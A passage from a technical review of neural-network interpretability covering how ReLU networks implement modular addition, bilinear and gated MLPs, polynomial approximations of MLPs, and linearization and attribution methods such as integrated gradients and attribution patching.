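to the logit for $c$, where $w_i$ is the neuron's overall weight. (If $\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}$ is negative, the cosine inside ReLU changes sign. That amounts to adding 180 degrees to every phase, which leaves $2\phi_i$ where it was.) A sum of this kind over evenly spread phases approximates an integral, in the same way that the areas of narrow rectangles approximate the area under a curve. Each neuron is one rectangle. The integral has an exact value:

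$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(s+\phi)]\cos(\omega c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos(\omega c-2s).$$

The substitution $\theta = s+\phi$, with $u = \omega c - 2s$, shows why. ReLU outputs zero where $\cos\theta$ is negative, so we only need to integrate $\cos\theta\,\cos(u+2\theta)$ from $-\pi/2$ to $\pi/2$. The second cosine expands to $\cos u\cos 2\theta - \sin u\sin 2\theta$. The sine term integrates to zero by symmetry, and the integral of $\cos\theta\cos 2\theta$ over that range is 2/3. Since $2s = \omega(a+b)$, the result is proportional to $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$, as the Fourier explanation requires.

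### A small case

One example has eight neurons with phases 45 degrees apart and equal weights of $2\pi/8$. For the logit of the right answer, $\omega c = 2s$ and the integral is 2/3.

At $s = 0$, the neuron with phase 0 outputs 1 and has an output weight of 1. Its two neighbors output 0.71, but their output weights are zero, and the other five neurons output 0. The sum is 1, and multiplying by $2\pi/8$ gives an estimate of 0.785. At $s = 22.5$ degrees, four neurons are active. Two output 0.92 with an output weight of 0.71, and two output 0.38 with an output weight of −0.71. The estimate is $2(0.653-0.271)\times 2\pi/8$, or 0.601. As the input varies, the estimate moves back and forth between these two values.

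| Evenly spaced neurons | Lowest estimate of 2/3 | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.601 | 0.785 |
| 16 | 0.653 | 0.693 |
| 32 | 0.663 | 0.673 |

The error can also change which answer gets the highest score. With eight neurons, $p = 59$ and only frequency 1, the network scores 3 slightly higher than the correct answer, 4, when the inputs are 1 and 3.

These eight neurons are an example circuit that Zhong and colleagues had written down, with each of its four absolute values split into two ReLUs. The integral shows what that circuit approximates and what happens as neurons are added.

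A Fourier series shows where the error comes from:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta) = \tfrac1\pi + \tfrac12\cos\theta + \tfrac{2}{3\pi}\cos2\theta - \tfrac{2}{15\pi}\cos4\theta + \tfrac{2}{35\pi}\cos6\theta - \dots$$

The network needs only the $\cos 2\theta$ term. The doubled phases in the output weights pick it out, and the other terms cancel, though not completely, when the neurons are added up. With $N$ evenly spaced neurons, the terms at frequencies $N-2$ and $N+2$ survive, along with some higher ones. For eight neurons, the first survivors are $\cos 6\theta$ and $\cos 10\theta$. The terms shrink roughly as the inverse square of their frequency, so doubling the number of neurons reduces the error by a factor of a little over four.

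In Fourier coordinates, the MLP can be described simply as doubling the angle. This description is approximate because ReLU acts on a finite number of neurons, and the error depends on the input. The arrangement of the neurons explains why the approximation is good and how it improves with width.

### How well trained networks fit

Yip and colleagues compared the sum over neurons with the integral for every input to the network they analyzed in detail. The error was 3% to 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighboring phases averaged 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons. If the phases of that many neurons were evenly spaced, the error would be about 0.1%. But the gaps had a standard deviation of 0.049 radians, nearly as large as their mean. The measured error therefore comes mainly from uneven phases and weights rather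 than too few neurons.

They also bounded the error without running the network on its inputs, in a number of steps proportional to the number of neurons. Some researchers treat the length of such a proof as a measure of understanding. The curve being integrated is never steeper than 2, so within each rectangle it differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these worst cases, plus an allowance for output phases that are not exactly doubled, gives bounds of 0.48 to 0.70 on the relative error. Any bound below 1 is informative, because predicting zero for every input would give an error of 1, but these bounds are more than ten times the measured error. They assume that every rectangle errs as much as possible in the same direction, whereas in the network the errors largely cancel. Yip and colleagues say they do not fully understand how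 the network arranges its rectangles so that this happens.

The figures above also cover only the $|x|/2$ half of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = x/2 + |x|/2$, since matrix multiplication can handle the linear half exactly. For the whole function, the best bound at frequency 12 was 0.55, above the average integral of 0.42, so it guaranteed nothing. At the other three frequencies, the bounds were 0.34 to 0.40, which is barely informative.

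Most of the other seeds fit the account. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. In 27 more, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons broke this pattern, and the remaining 24 networks deviated further. Yip and colleagues ran the later checks only on the first 100 networks. The doubled-phase relation held closely at every frequency the network used in 78 of them, and the gaps between phases had a standard deviation smaller than their mean in 54. These 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total, counting each network separately, and all the measured errors were below 0.1 for 295 of them.

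### Secondary frequencies

This account does not fully explain the logits. If the MLP only doubled angles, the logits should follow the pizza formula and shrink toward zero when $a$ and $b$ lie opposite each other. But when Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the logits of their main network, the clock formula fit better, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86 for the pizza formula. For the part of the logits that passes through $|x|/2$, the pizza formula fit better, with an R² of 0.99 compared with 0.85 for the clock formula. The linear half of ReLU, which contributes nothing in the idealized integral, made the pizza's logits look like the clock's.

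It does so through a small second component in the neurons' inputs. This component usually has twice the neuron's main frequency, and its phase is $2\phi_i$ plus 180 degrees. A neuron with main frequency 12, for example, also responds weakly at frequency 24. The linear half of ReLU passes this signal straight to the output weights, whose phase is also $2\phi_i$, so the signal survives the sum over neurons. With two positive constants $C$ and $D$, the logit becomes

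$$\Big(C\,\Big|\cos\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\Big| - D\cos\omega(a-b)\Big)\cos\omega(a+b-c).$$

When $a$ and $b$ are opposite, the first term in the bracket is zero and $\cos\omega(a-b)$ is −1, so the second term adds $D$. When $a$ and $b$ are equal, the second term subtracts $D$. If $D$ were a quarter of $C$, the bracket would run from $0.25C$ to $0.75C$ instead of from 0 to $C$. The correction strengthens the logits where the pizza method is weakest and makes them depend less on $a - b$. Across the seeds, about 84% of neurons had their second-largest component at twice the main frequency.

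Zhong and colleagues had already found this component, which they called the "accompanying pizza", and derived the same formula for its effect. They concluded that it played little part in the final predictions, since predictions from the main circles alone were 99.7% accurate and those from the accompanying ones alone only 16.7%. Both findings can be true, because a correction can greatly change the size of the logits without changing which one is largest. Explanations that keep only the largest components can also be wrong. In most neurons, everything outside the main frequency makes up less than 4% of the input's variance, yet leaving it out gives the wrong formula for the logits.

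### Replacing ReLU

If the network relies only on the $\cos 2\theta$ term, other activation functions that produce this term should work with the same weights. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* by training a two-layer ReLU network with 512 neurons on all pairs modulo 23, then replacing ReLU without retraining.

| Function after training | Loss | Accuracy |
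|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.00000001 | 100% |
| $\lvert x\rvert$ | 0.000 | 100% |
| $x^2$ | 0.000 | 100% |
| $x^4$ | 0.00003 | 100% |
| $x^8$ | 0.051 | 100% |
| $\log(1+e^{2x})$ | 0.0012 | 100% |
| $e^x$ | 0.00065 | 100% |
| $x$ | 4.246 | 4.1% |
| $x^3$ | 3.891 | 3.6% |

Random guessing would get 4.3% right. He and colleagues attribute the pattern to even-order components, meaning the part of a function that stays the same when its input changes sign. The Fourier series leads to the same conclusion. The odd functions $x$ and $x^3$ turn $\cos\theta$ into a mixture of $\cos\theta$ and $\cos 3\theta$, with no $\cos 2\theta$. The square gives $\cos^2\theta = \frac12 + \frac12\cos 2\theta$, which contains the $\cos 2\theta$ term the network needs and no other harmonic. The loss is probably higher for $x^8$ because this function raises the factor $\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}$ to the eighth power, which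 makes the logits very small for many pairs of inputs.

The network also had the doubled phases and evenly spread input phases that Yip and colleagues found, so these patterns don't depend on the transformer architecture. The solution relies on the arrangement of the neurons to cancel the unwanted terms, but the swap shows that it doesn't require ReLU's corner at zero.

If the network uses the square instead of ReLU, its logits can be calculated exactly. He and colleagues consider an idealized network that uses every frequency equally, with balanced phases. They prove that its logits have one peak at $a+b$ and two peaks half as high at $2a$ and $2b$. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the largest logit is at 8, and the next largest are at 6 and 10. The false peaks come from the factor $\cos^2\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}$, so the weakness of the pizza method remains even when the neurons are arranged perfectly.

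The even part of the activation function may also help explain why training finds such solutions. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, analyze training from small initial weights with smooth activation functions such as GELU. On the full addition table, the main force on the weights is proportional to the activation function's second-order coefficient. This force acts on each frequency separately, so one frequency outgrows the rest within a neuron, and the output phase comes to equal the sum of the two input phases. If both inputs share an embedding, that sum is twice the input phase. However, Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proves that a single ReLU neuron trained alone can, with positive probability, stop responding to any input while its weights still mix more than one frequency.

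### Cosines or square waves

A neuron's weights may not form a cosine even when the neuron has a clear main frequency. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained ReLU networks with 256 neurons on addition modulo 97, with separate input weights for $a$ and $b$. The input weights of most neurons were close to square waves, which switch between a high and a low value. A pure cosine accounts for about 81% of a square wave's variance, so describing these neurons by one frequency leaves out much more than it does in the networks of Yip and colleagues.

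To test whether the shape matters, Swaroop built networks by hand with random phases and cosine output weights, and varied the input weights and the activation function. The table gives the networks' average accuracy.

| Neurons | ReLU, cosine inputs | ReLU, square inputs | $x^2$, cosine inputs | $x^2$, square inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 36.5% | 44.5% | 95.6% | 80.2% |
| 128 | 74.8% | 79.7% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
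| 256 | 97.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 512 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Square waves work slightly better with ReLU, and cosines work better with the square function. Swaroop suggests that this is why ReLU networks learn square waves. The table also shows that, with cosine weights, 64 neurons that square their inputs do almost as well as 256 ReLU neurons. This is consistent with the fact that squaring a cosine produces no higher terms that have to cancel.

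Accuracy could not show which description of the trained networks was right. Replacing all the weights with ideal cosines gave 99.96% accuracy, and using square waves for the inputs gave 99.92%, compared with 99.98% for the original. A replacement can also be more accurate than the network it describes. When Swaroop trained networks with 30% of the labels corrupted, they got 0.4% of unseen sums right, but networks rebuilt from their main frequencies and phases got 95.8%. The rebuilt networks show that the weights contained a working method for addition, but they are almost entirely wrong as a description of what the original networks did.

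### How far the method reaches

ReLU networks need many neurons here because ReLU is mismatched with the Fourier components, not because the task itself requires them. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, prove that a network whose activation function is a sine needs only two neurons to add any fixed number of inputs exactly. The two neurons can compute the sine and cosine of the total angle, which the output weights combine into a score for each possible answer. A ReLU network without constant terms needs at least $(m-p)/(p+2)$ neurons to add $m$ numbers modulo $p$, so its width has to grow with $m$. This lower bound is negative for the two-number networks in this section, so it doesn't constrain their width.

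Yip and colleagues state general conditions for the integral method that do not require cosines. One must be able to order the neurons along a single variable, as the phase does here. The weight of each neuron must roughly match the gap between its neighbors, and neighboring neurons must have similar outputs on every input. An integral can then replace the sum over neurons, and sometimes it has a simple formula. The symmetry of the cycle makes such an ordering natural in modular addition, but a neuron that responds to academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text has no obvious place along a single variable. Yip and colleagues describe their approach as highly labor-intensive even for this small network, and say that it would need automated tools to be practical.

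## Gates, products and polynomial approximations

The networks for modular addition had to approximate products of features with many ReLU neurons. A gated MLP multiplies directly, because each hidden unit computes $\sigma(w\cdot x)\,(v\cdot x)$, where $w$ and $v$ are the unit's rows of $W$ and $V$. If the input is a sum of features, each feature adds a term to $v\cdot x$. The gate $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ multiplies all these terms by the same number, which depends on every feature with a component along $w$.

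Suppose a feature adds 2 to $v\cdot x$ and has no effect on the gate. When the gate is 3, the feature adds 6 to the unit's output, and when the gate is 0.1, it adds 0.2. The effect can also change sign, because Swish, the function in SwiGLU, falls as low as about −0.28 for negative inputs. The feature therefore has a nearly fixed effect only across inputs where the gate stays nearly constant.

### Without an activation function

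In a bilinear layer like Shazeer's, each hidden unit is a product of two linear functions. Let $r$ be a direction in the layer's output, and let $p_a$ be the output vector of unit $a$. The output along $r$ is

$$\sum_a (r\cdot p_a)(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x) = x^{\top}Q\,x, \qquad Q = \sum_a (r\cdot p_a)\,w_a v_a^{\top}.$$

This is a quadratic form: it multiplies every pair of input entries by a coefficient and adds up the results. Since $x_i x_j$ equals $x_j x_i$, we can replace $Q$ by its symmetric part, $(Q+Q^{\top})/2$, without changing the output. Stacking the matrices for all output coordinates $k$ gives a third-order tensor, a three-way table of numbers with $y_k = \sum_{ij} T_{kij}\,x_i x_j$. (Query-key scores in attention are quadratic forms too, but combine vectors from two positions.)

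If $x = \sum_i f_i d_i$, substitution gives

$$x^{\top}Q\,x = \sum_{i,j} f_i f_j\,(d_i^{\top}Q\,d_j).$$

The result is exact for any directions $d_i$ that add up to $x$. They need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than $x$ has dimensions. If a sparse autoencoder leaves part of $x$ unexplained, that part can be added as one more term. A quadratic form, unlike ReLU, is equally simple to write in any linear coordinates.

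The drawback is the number of coefficients, one for every pair of features. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) used dictionaries of 2,048 features for a small language model, which gives about 2.1 million pairs for each output direction. But only 30 features are active at once, so at most 465 pairs contribute on any one input.

### An example with two features

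Let $x_1$ be the strength of a feature for negation and $x_2$ the strength of a feature for negative sentiment. Suppose a bilinear layer has two outputs, $y_1 = x_1x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1^2 - x_2^2$. Their matrices are

$$Q_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0 & \tfrac12\\ \tfrac12 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix},$$

and together they form a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor.

Any symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and in those coordinates the quadratic form has no mixed terms:

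$$x^{\top}Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2.$$

For a single output direction, the layer is thus equivalent to a set of neurons that square their inputs. The eigenvectors of $Q_1$ are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalues ½ and −½. If $a$ and $b$ are the coordinates along them, $y_1 = \tfrac12(a^2-b^2)$. This output works like a logical AND of negation and negative sentiment. With negation alone at strength 1, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.71 and their squares cancel, so the output is 0, as it is with negative sentiment alone. With both features at strength 1, $a$ is 1.41 and $b$ is 0, so the output is 1.

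The second output has no mixed terms in the original coordinates, but it becomes $2ab$ in the new ones. No single basis removes the mixed terms from both outputs. An eigendecomposition simplifies one output direction at a time, and the researcher has to choose the direction.

### What the eigenvectors showed

Pearce and colleagues first trained image classifiers with one bilinear layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on a similar set of clothing pictures. They used the score for each class as the output direction. For the digit 5, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues detect the horizontal top stroke at different positions. The top eigenvectors were similar across training runs. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier paper on the same method, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only ten eigenvectors per digit in a model of width 300 and lost less than 1%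 of accuracy.

In one test with a known answer, a network had to label an image "true" if it resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. The weights gave a single large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector was enough to do the task. This was a favorable case, because a squared dot product responds to both a pattern and its negative. In other cases, the same property can give an eigenvector two unrelated meanings.

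The language experiments used sparse autoencoder features before and after a bilinear MLP. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, one output feature is active on words such as "not" and "never" and raises the scores of positive words such as "good". Negation features and features that favor negative words together strongly activate it but have little effect alone, as in the AND example. The two dominant eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66. An approximation using only their eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation, so it leaves much of the activation unexplained. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this example by hand.

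Across three models, the largest with 335 million parameters, an approximation using only two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with most output features. These correlations cover only inputs where the feature was active, so they don't measure how often the approximation would wrongly activate a feature. The result also depended on the dictionary. Training a sparse autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, though the autoencoder's reconstruction error hardly changed.

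Leaving out the activation function reduced performance only slightly. In six-layer models trained for the same time, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.336 with SwiGLU. When trained on the same amount of data, SwiGLU reached 1.321, and it needed 6% less data to match the bilinear model. The method still needs meaningful output directions, which in deep models usually come from a dictionary trained on data.

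### What the activation function takes away

*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that the exact tensor no longer exists when the gate uses Swish or GELU. With Swish, no single quadratic form describes the unit over the whole input range. Swish is close to $z$ for large positive inputs, where a SwiGLU unit behaves like a bilinear one, and close to zero for large negative inputs. Near zero it is approximately $z/2 + z^2/4$, and the squared term adds a cubic term to the unit's output.

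With the simpler ReLU gate, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)\,x_2$ outputs $\tfrac12(a^2-b^2)$ in the rotated coordinates if $a+b$ is positive, and zero otherwise. As in the two-neuron ReLU layer, which rule applies depends on both coordinates. Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, describes such a layer as piecewise quadratic, whereas a ReLU MLP is piecewise linear. When fitting smooth one-dimensional curves, doubling the number of units should cut the error to about an eighth with ReLU gates and about a quarter with the MLP, and Queiruga's measurements agreed. This may help explain why gated layers performed better in Shazeer's comparison, but Queiruga tested only small networks on simple problems.

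*Tensor Methods for Language Models* also states that getting a bilinear MLP requires training from scratch. Pearce and colleagues had some success converting an existing model instead. They took TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, and gradually made its gates linear during further training. After 400 million tokens, the loss was about 0.05 higher than in a control that kept its gates, and the gap was still shrinking. The converted model can be rewritten exactly, but its weights differ from the original's, so an explanation of one model is only indirect evidence about the other.

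### The best polynomial under Gaussian inputs

Another option is to leave the network as it is and find the polynomial closest to it. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derived formulas for the polynomial with the smallest average squared error, assuming Gaussian inputs. They argue for this distribution because it assumes the least about the data given its means and covariances.

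The derivation rests on Stein's lemma. If $z$ and $x_j$ are jointly Gaussian, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\sigma(z),\,x_j) = \mathbb{E}[\sigma'(z)]\;\mathrm{Cov}(z,\,x_j).$$

For a standard normal input, this follows from integration by parts, because the slope of the normal density is $-z$ times the density. Ordinary least squares multiplies the covariance between outputs and inputs by the inverse covariance of the inputs. Applying the lemma to each neuron's input $z_i$ then gives the matrix of the best linear fit:

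$$W_{\text{out}}\;\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(z_i)]\big)\;W_{\text{in}}.$$

The linear fit keeps the network's weights and replaces each activation function with a straight line that has the function's average slope. For ReLU, the average slope is the fraction of inputs on which the neuron is above zero. The quadratic fit also uses the average curvature. The same approach works for gated units.

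Consider one ReLU neuron with a standard normal input. Its average slope is ½ and its average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.399. The slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, which makes the average curvature equal to the normal density there, also 0.399. The best quadratic fit is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \approx 0.399 + 0.5\,z + 0.199\,(z^2-1).$$

For a ReLU with standard normal input, the average of the squared output is ½, and subtracting the squared mean, $1/(2\pi)$, leaves a variance of 0.341. The linear term explains ¼, which is 73% of the variance. The quadratic term is uncorrelated with it and adds $1/(4\pi)$, for a total of 97%. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) derives the same values of $1/(2\pi)$, ¼ and $1/(4\pi)$ differently. A gated unit is harder to fit. If a ReLU gate's input and the value the gate multiplies are independent standard normal variables, the best linear fit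 explains 32% of the variance and the best quadratic fit explains 82%.

### The MNIST experiment

Belrose and Rigg trained a ReLU MLP with one hidden layer on MNIST and fitted polynomials to it throughout training. They assumed the inputs came from a mixture of ten Gaussian distributions, one for each digit, with that digit's mean and covariance. They computed the linear fit directly from the formulas. The quadratic fit was too large to compute this way, since 784 pixels have 307,720 pairwise products, counting squares. They calculated it for standard normal inputs instead, then refined it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture.

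In the first few hundred training steps, the linear and quadratic fits both explained more and more of the variance in the network's outputs, but this trend disappeared when Belrose and Rigg compared the predicted probabilities instead. Between 500 and about 4,000 steps, the linear fit became sharply worse while the quadratic fit hardly changed. Belrose and Rigg interpret this as a phase in which the network learns mainly quadratic features. At the end of training, the quadratic fit explained over 95% of the variance.

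They also tested whether the linear fit had found directions the network depends on. The fit maps 784 pixels to ten class scores, so its singular vectors give ten directions in the input. Removing the top four from the test images reduced the ReLU network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it to about chance, although people could still read the digits. This is strong evidence that the network depends on these directions, but it does not show how the network combines them.

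MNIST suits the method unusually well, because people struggle to distinguish real digits from samples of the Gaussian mixture. Belrose and Rigg warn that the Gaussian mixture assumption may not suit other data. They also warn that if the best quadratic fits poorly, the method offers few alternatives, because higher-degree polynomials need too many coefficients.

### Rare inputs and language models

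A fit that is good on average can be poor where it matters. At $z = -5$, the quadratic approximation to ReLU gives 2.7 instead of 0, and at $z = 5$ it gives 7.7 instead of 5. Such inputs are so rare under a normal distribution that they barely affect the 97%. The figure also assumes that the neuron is active half the time. If a negative constant is added to its input, so that it is active less often, the same formulas give much lower values:

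| Inputs on which the neuron is active | Variance explained, linear fit | Variance explained, quadratic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 97% |
| 16% | 37% | 80% |
| 2.3% | 9% | 35% |

Low-degree polynomials therefore poorly approximate neurons that detect rare features. Language models have many rare features, and their activations are not Gaussian. The residual-stream coordinates that Elhage and colleagues measured had much heavier tails than a Gaussian.

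Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitted linear maps to MLPs using real activations. In three 12-layer models, the best linear map explained between about 20% and more than 99% of the variance in the MLP's output, depending on the layer. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width and both use GELU, but they differ in which layers are nearly linear. Whipp concludes that training, not the activation function, determines which layers are nearly linear. In two layers of the larger TinyLlama, a linear map explained only 4% to 7% of the variance.

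Adding a quadratic term of rank 16 to the linear fit usually raised the explained variance by less than one percentage point, and never by more than 13. The gain for a single ReLU neuron was 24 points, but the two fits are not equivalent, because the Gaussian formula gives each of thousands of neurons its own quadratic term. The result rules out a simple quadratic remainder but not a complicated one.

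Whipp also put each linear map back into its model and measured the change in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. The original perplexity was about 64 for GPT-2 and 41 for llama-160m.

| Model and layer (counting from 0) | Variance explained | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 95% | 1.1 |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 67% | 5.5 |
| llama-160m, layer 0 | 96% | 76 |
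| llama-160m, layer 3 | 98% | 40 |
| llama-160m, layer 10 | 56% | 8.8 |

The share of variance explained is a poor guide to the damage, partly because a few very large coordinates can dominate the variance. In layer 2 of GPT-2, the linear map explained 99.6% of the variance overall but only 16% for the median output coordinate.

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) found that, in larger models, replacing a single MLP with a linear map often raises perplexity only slightly. In GPT-2 Large, the increase was at most 3.7% for any layer. In Pythia-2.8B, it was 1.9% for layer 10 but 513% for layer 0. The replacement made almost no difference at most token positions, and a small share of positions accounted for most of the harm. These positions were hard to identify in advance. Lists of tokens that seemed to need the nonlinearity in one set of Wikipedia articles were almost useless on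 another. The paper's title is fair as a statement about average text, but an explanation built on the linear map would fail on the inputs where the MLP does something a linear map cannot.

### Architectures that drop the elementwise step

If polynomial approximations to existing networks are unreliable, one can train networks that are exactly polynomial. Depth is then the main difficulty, because the degree can double with each layer. One bilinear layer has degree two, and a stack of twelve could reach degree 4,096. *Weight-based Decomposition* decomposed a two-layer image classifier by treating each eigenvector of the second layer as an output direction for the first. The number of first-layer eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth, and the paper concludes that this procedure is unlikely to be useful by itself for realistic models.

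Some questions can be answered without writing out the whole polynomial. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) compare transformers made entirely of products, with the softmax in attention replaced by a product of two sets of scores. They calculate the cosine similarity of two networks' outputs averaged over Gaussian inputs, working from the weights one layer at a time. A score of exactly 1 guarantees that the networks compute the same function up to a positive factor, on every input. No such guarantee is possible for a polynomial fitted to a ReLU network. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier to label any picture with a small black diamond as a 9. The change affected their measure but did not show up when they compared outputs on clean images. A score just below 1 is weaker evidence, because polynomials of high degree can still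 differ greatly on extreme inputs.

Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained models of this kind with about 500 million parameters. Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers made almost no difference. With softmax attention replaced as well, the model needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss, despite having 10% more parameters. Smaller versions did much worse, and Riggs's estimate for the attention variant ranges from 15% worse to 10% better than softmax. The models normalize queries and keys, so they are not entirely polynomial.

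Sparsely gated linear neurons take a different approach. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaces the MLP with a large pool of neurons that have no activation function, and uses only a few for each token:

$$y = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{selected}} g_i\; w_i^{\text{out}}\,(w_i^{\text{in}}\cdot x).$$

A small gating network scores all the neurons, and the eight with the highest scores enter the sum, weighted by their scores $g_i$. (The full layer adds up several such sums.) The scores are linear in the input, so as long as the selection stays the same, this is a bilinear layer with eight hidden units. The only other nonlinearity is the selection itself, so a feature that changes which neurons are selected can change the effects of all the other features.

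The new layer achieved lower perplexity than standard MLPs at equal training compute, in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Adding an activation function to it raised perplexity in a model with 1.2 billion parameters from 18.2 to 20.6 with Swish and 21.1 with ReLU. The compute budgets were small by current standards, and equal compute does not mean equal training time on existing hardware.

Schug tested interpretability only on a four-layer model trained on children's stories. The layer's weights $g$ for "dog" were similar to its weights for other animals, and its weights for one character's name were similar to those for other names. Swapping in the weights from another sentence, such as one about a different animal, shifted the prediction only moderately toward the adjective that fits that sentence. These weights identify which linear map the layer applied to a token. Holding them, the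 attention patterns and the normalization factors at their values for one input makes the whole network up to the final softmax a single linear map plus a constant.

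## Linearization around a single input

Linearization replaces a nonlinear function with a linear one that matches it at or near a single input, rather than approximating it across many inputs. Researchers use the word for at least three calculations, which can give opposite signs for the same effect.

### Tangent, secant and path average

Suppose a neuron with activation function σ receives the input $z$.

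- The tangent is the derivative $\sigma'(z)$, the rate at which the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- The secant is the ratio $\sigma(z)/z$. Multiplying it by the input gives back the output exactly, so one can treat the neuron as if it multiplied its input by a fixed factor.
- The path average is the average of $\sigma'$ between a chosen baseline $z_0$ and $z$, which equals $(\sigma(z)-\sigma(z_0))/(z-z_0)$. Multiplying it by the distance from the baseline gives the exact difference in output.

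For ReLU, the tangent and the secant agree everywhere except at zero. For GELU, which is $z\,\Phi(z)$, the secant is $\Phi(z)$ and the tangent is $\Phi(z) + z\,\varphi(z)$, where φ is the normal density. At $z = -1$ the secant is 0.159 and the tangent is −0.083. The signs differ because GELU is negative at $z = -1$ and still decreasing, with its minimum near $z = -0.75$. The path average from a baseline of 0 equals the secant, since GELU(0) is 0, but from a baseline of 1 to $z = -1$ it is 0.5.

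| Input moves from −1 to | True change in output | Tangent predicts | Secant predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | −0.007 | −0.008 | +0.016 |
| 0 | +0.159 | −0.083 | +0.159 |
| 2 | +2.11 | −0.25 | +0.48 |

The tangent is the right choice for the small change. The secant exactly predicts the effect of setting the input to zero, and its prediction for the large change at least has the correct sign.

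### Dividing an output among features

With several features, the path average becomes a method called integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017. As Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov explain in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), it moves all the features together in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, averages each feature's slope along the way, and multiplies by the distance the feature moved:

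$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

A unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ from two features, both with strength 1, outputs 1. The slope with respect to each feature is 1, so multiplying slope by strength gives each feature a credit of 1, and the credits add up to twice the output. Removing either feature also lowers the output by 1, to 0. For integrated gradients from zero, both features equal α along the path. The unit is off until α reaches ½ and has slope 1 after that, so each feature gets a credit of 0.5. The secant factor is 1, so the unit becomes $a + b - 1$, with a credit of 1 for each feature and −1 for the constant.

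These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. The slope gives the effect of strengthening a feature slightly. Removal gives the effect of deleting one feature while keeping the other. Integrated gradients split the change in output from the baseline between the features. The secant gives the output as a sum of terms, with the unit's on/off state held fixed.

A second unit shows what integrated gradients leave out. For strengths of zero or more, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$ rises with $a+b$ until it reaches 1 and then stays there. When each feature is either 0 or 1, this unit computes OR, whereas the first computes AND.

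| Unit, with both features at 1 | Slope times strength | Cost of removing one | Cost of removing both | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 each | 1 | 1 | 0.5 each |
| OR | 0 each | 0 | 1 | 0.5 each |

Integrated gradients give the same credits for the AND unit and the OR unit, although the features interact in opposite ways. For the OR unit, neither feature appears to matter if we look at the slopes or remove one feature at a time. How integrated gradients divide the credit also depends on the path. If we raise $a$ to 1 first and then $b$, the AND unit's whole output is credited to $b$.

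### Attribution patching

Activation patching measures a component's effect by changing its activation. For example, a language model should predict "are" after "The keys on the cabinet" and "is" after "The key on the cabinet". The researcher runs both prompts, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and records the change in some score $M$, such as the probability of "are" minus that of "is". Each component needs its own run, and on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, *AtP*, 2024).

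Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. If the component's activation is $a$ and the patch changes it by $\delta$, the estimate is

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta.$$

This is the tangent approximation, applied to everything in the network after the component. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are.

Kramár and colleagues describe two ways the estimate can miss important components. One is saturation, where the network is at a flat point and the patch moves it far away. For example, if only one token's attention score varies, its softmax weight follows an S-shaped curve. If the other scores are fixed so that the weight is ½ at a score of 0, a score of 5 gives a weight of 0.993 and a slope of only 0.0066. A patch that lowers the score to −5 reduces the weight by 0.987, but the tangent at 5 gives a reduction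 of only 0.066. To fix this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the network.

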